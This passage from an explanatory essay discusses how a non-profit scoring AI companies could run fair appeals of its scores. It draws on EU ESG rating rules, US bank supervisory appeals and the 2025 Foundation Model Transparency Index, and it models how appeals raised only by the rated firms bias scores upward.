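After a rating is published, the same regulation lets the rated company and users of the rating complain about the facts, how the rater applied its method, or whether the rating represents the company fairly. Staff who had no part in the rating must investigate. Anyone else with a stake in the matter can submit a "reasoned concern", giving a name and position, and all but the smallest raters must try to reply within 30 working days. An investor can therefore complain that a rating is too high, which the rated company has no reason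 to do.

Non-profits that publish ESG ratings free of charge are exempt from the law, though it encourages them to follow its transparency rules where they can. A non-profit that published free scores of AI firms could sensibly adopt the law's complaint procedure voluntarily. The law improves raters' procedures but bars public authorities from interfering with the content of ESG ratings.

### Why American banks seldom appeal

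American regulators examine most banks about once a year and rate their financial health. A bad rating can make a bank's deposit insurance more expensive or limit the business it may do. In 1994 Congress required each federal banking regulator to offer internal appeals, but banks have hardly used them. *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (Hill, 2015) counts the appeal decisions from 1995 to 2012, although the Federal Reserve had no figures for the earliest of those years.

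| Regulator | Appeals decided |
|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | 157 |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | 63 |
| Federal Reserve | 25 |
| National Credit Union Administration | 6 |

These regulators examined thousands of institutions every year. Hill found evidence against the view of an official at the credit union regulator, who took the small number of appeals as a sign that examinations were working. In a 2010 survey, 21% of credit unions said they had wanted to appeal but had not done so. Two-thirds of them feared that examiners would retaliate, and nearly as many thought an appeal would make no difference. Unhappy credit unions may have been more likely to answer the survey, but even a fraction of that 21% would far exceed the six appeals.

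The belief that appeals are futile has some basis. The credit union regulator's committee had overturned only one decision, which concerned a $5,000 grant. At the OCC, about 1% of institutions appealed in 2024 and the agency won more than 90% of cases, according to Mondaq's *OCC proposes rule to restructure supervisory appeals process*. The OCC also sided with its examiners in all 12 fair lending appeals between 2017 and 2024, according to Starling Insights. If each bank had had a one in five chance of winning, the probability of 12 straight losses would have been only about 7%, though the examiners may have been right every time.

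In February 2026 the OCC proposed an appeals board that would decide each case afresh, without deferring to the examiners. The FDIC has gone further, with an office whose three-member panels include at least one person who has supervised banks and one who has worked in the industry. No current FDIC employee can serve. Under the FDIC's *Guidelines for Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations*, the panel defers to neither side, but the bank has to prove its case, and the panel ignores anything the bank has fixed since the examination. The FDIC first created such an office in 2021 but abolished it in 2022, before it had heard a case. *FDIC launches supervisory appeals panel* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the new office opened in August 2026 with three officials.

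An appeal can also replace a sound decision with a bad one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Challenging Banking Agency Examination Results*, by a lawyer whose firm could earn fees from such cases, encourages banks to appeal more. One of its success stories is a 2012 Federal Reserve decision that let a bank count $8.4 million from a share sale towards its capital. A footnote identifies the bank as Waccamaw Bank, whose failure led the Federal Reserve to overhaul its appeals process. The failure doesn't prove that the examiners had been right about the $8.4 million, but it makes the case a weak argument for appealing.

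AI firms would probably be less afraid to appeal than banks are. Most banks that appealed to the FDIC were small community banks facing a regulator with great power over them, whereas a frontier developer is far richer than any non-profit that grades it. A smaller AI company might still worry that next year's graders would hold its appeal against it. The scorer could hide appeals from the people who will grade the firm next, and ask the firm a year later whether it noticed any change in treatment. Ombudsmen at the bank regulators already contact banks after an appeal to ask about retaliation.

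### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

AI companies have already shown how they behave when they can contest a score. Each year since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored developers of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) on how much they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and labour that went into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it.

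The team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers then marked each company independently on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 marks and settled the other 138 by discussion.

In August 2025 the team began sending all 13 companies their draft marks, with a justification for each. Companies had a week to respond, and many then exchanged long emails and held meetings with the team. The average company clarified, corrected or added to its disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and its score rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points, and finished with 66.

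The final average was 40.69, so companies averaged about 31 before they responded. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the Index all finished in the middle. The average was 58 in 2024, but 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged, so part of the fall is probably due to harder indicators.

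Part of the 9.71-point rise came from companies showing that the researchers had missed a document, which made the score more accurate. Part came from companies disclosing something new to win the point. A transparency index has good reason to welcome new disclosures, because it exists to encourage them. But a cooperation scorer should separate corrections from new disclosures and follow the FDIC's rule of judging the year as it was. An overdue warning that a firm sends after seeing its draft score would then count only towards the next score.

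The procedure also gave companies no reason to mention points they did not deserve. Suppose the researchers had wrongly denied a company five points and wrongly awarded it five others. Its total would have been correct, but if it had contested only the missing points, it would have finished five points too high.

### How appeals push scores up

The same thing happens when errors vary in size. Suppose that a scorer's errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Half of all scores are then too high, by an average of σ × √(2/π), or about 0.8σ, and the other half are too low by the same amount. If firms get every low score corrected and nobody challenges a high one, half the scores are now exactly right and the other half are still about 0.8σ too high. The average score has therefore risen by:

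½ × σ × √(2/π) = σ ÷ √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

If σ is 0.3 grade points, the average rises by 0.12. In the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, second-place OpenAI scored 0.27 points above third-place Google DeepMind, so the bias would be nearly half that gap.

Appeals, like inflated indicators, do harm mainly through differences between firms, in this case because some appeal more successfully than others. Suppose OpenAI deserves a score 0.27 higher than Google DeepMind's. Without appeals, errors would still put Google DeepMind ahead about 26% of the time. If only Google DeepMind appealed, and it won every appeal, that would rise to about 32%.

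Yet one-sided appeals also make individual scores more accurate. The typical error (root mean square) falls from 0.30 to 0.21 because appeals remove the half of the errors that made scores too low. Abolishing appeals would remove the bias by bringing those errors back. It makes more sense to correct the scores that are too high as well.

### Remedies for one-sided appeals

If appeals correct a share *q* of the deflated scores and challenges from others correct a share *r* of the inflated ones, whatever the size of the error, the bias becomes (*q* − *r*) × 0.4σ. With σ at 0.3, *q* at 80% and *r* at 50%, it falls from 0.12 to about 0.04. A scorer can keep the bias small without catching every inflated score, as long as it catches them at about the rate that firms catch deflated ones.

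Rivals are best placed to challenge a high mark for cooperation because they know which warnings they received. They also have a motive to challenge it, but some may do so to harass a competitor, so the scorer should demand evidence before it opens a case. Staff may know about a warning that their firm never sent, and they need to be able to give the scorer their names without the firm finding out. Stakeholders in the EU procedure lack this protection and may be reluctant to complain about an employer. Members of the public will mostly know less, but they can spot a claim that contradicts a published document.

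Outsiders, such as rival firms, cannot challenge a score until they see it. Showing drafts to every rival would leak confidential information and start the lobbying early, so the firm being scored will always be able to respond first. The scorer can make up for this by accepting outside challenges for a month after publication and then issuing one set of corrections. It still needs to run its own random checks, in case rivals agree not to challenge each other.

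A second remedy is to let a review lower a score as well as raise it. By itself this achieves little, because a firm that knows its own conduct will contest only the marks that are too low. Suppose that of a firm's twelve marks, four are 6 points too low, four are 6 points too high and four are correct. The firm contests the four low ones, and correcting them leaves its average 2 points too high, even if the reviewer has the power to lower contested marks. If the reviewer also re-marks four of the other eight at random, this will on average correct two of the high ones and reduce the error to 1 point.

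But the threat of a lower mark can deter honest firms from appealing, as fear of retaliation deters banks. An appeal should therefore lower a firm's mark only under a published rule that applies to every appeal, never at the discretion of the person whose work the firm has criticised.

Both the firm and the reviewer need deadlines. One or two days is too short for a firm to check twelve marks against its incident records, and the 60 days that some banks get would leave an annual score out of date. Two weeks for the firm and a month for the reviewer seem about right. The scorer should publish on the announced date, labelling a mark "under review" if necessary. Otherwise a company that expects a bad grade could use an appeal to delay publication until after it had sold its shares.

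Publishing appeal decisions makes it harder for a firm to win by pressure. Hill recommends this for banks, with the bank's name removed. When Hill wrote, the OCC and the FDIC already released summaries or edited decisions, while the Federal Reserve released none. With only six AI firms, hiding the name would rarely work, so the scorer should name the firm and remove only the secrets. Other firms can then ask for the same treatment, so the scorer has to consider whether it would give all six a point on the same argument. Wan and colleagues made a few changes of this kind, applying their criteria more consistently across companies.

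The record should also cover informal contact. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article advises banks that the easiest time to change a finding is before the examiners issue it. Governments that disliked their Doing Business rank complained privately to the World Bank's managers. A scorer can follow the EU's rule for credit ratings and disclose next to each mark whether the mark changed after the firm saw the draft, and why.

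Finally, the scorer can limit appeals to errors of fact, such as "You overlooked four of our warnings", and errors of procedure, such as "Only one person marked us when your rules require two". A firm could not appeal on the ground that "Our warnings deserved 70, not 60", because that is a matter of judgement, and a second marker's 70 would not show that the first marker was wrong. This limit excludes most of the arguments that a rich firm could make at length, but it also leaves some real errors in place, because a marker can get every fact right and still be unreasonably harsh. To catch some of these errors, the scorer could let a firm ask for a third marker if the original two were far apart, say by more than 20 points.

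Questions of fact can't always be separated from questions of definition. Whether UnitedHealthcare's representative had "connected" with a silent caller, for example, depended on how CMS defined a successful call. When a definition can be read in more than one way, the reviewer should decide what it means, and the scorer should apply that reading to every firm.

### Can a small scorer afford appeals?

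A rich firm could contest every mark, every year, until the scorer ran out of money or started marking generously to avoid disputes. Generous marking would be worse, because nobody outside would see it. If six firms each contested all twelve of their marks and each review took ten hours, the reviews would take 720 hours, or 18 weeks of full-time work for one person. For a non-profit with a handful of staff, this could take up much of the time it needs to collect the next year's evidence.

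However, a scorer that hears no appeals will leave easily fixed errors in place, and firms will be right to complain. CMS ignored a complaint about a single phone call and ended up in federal court over it. A private scorer is less likely to lose in court, but it depends on firms to answer its questions and open their records, and a justified grievance gives a firm an excuse to stop cooperating.

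The first objection is a good reason to limit appeals, but not to refuse them. If each firm could contest only three marks a year, the reviews would take at most 180 hours, or four and a half weeks. A firm that won a challenge could get it back, so a firm with many real errors in its score would not run out of challenges. Each challenge could be limited to two pages plus evidence, which would give a large legal team little advantage over one engineer who knows the records. A fee would also discourage weak appeals, but it would deter a small lab much more than a large one.

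The scorer also needs reviewers whom neither side can punish. It could appoint two or three people for fixed terms, pay them from the same fund as the evaluators, and bar them from working for a scored firm for some time afterwards. People do move between these organisations. One of the lead researchers on the 2025 transparency index joined Google that October, after the team had settled the scores, and a colleague then reviewed his contributions. The EU makes ESG analysts wait nine months before taking a senior management post at a company they rated.

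After a few years, the scorer should check how often its reviewers overturn a mark. If they almost never do, as at the OCC, firms will suspect that appealing is pointless. If they overturn half the marks that firms contest, the original marking is too careless, and the scorer should spend more on it and less on appeals.
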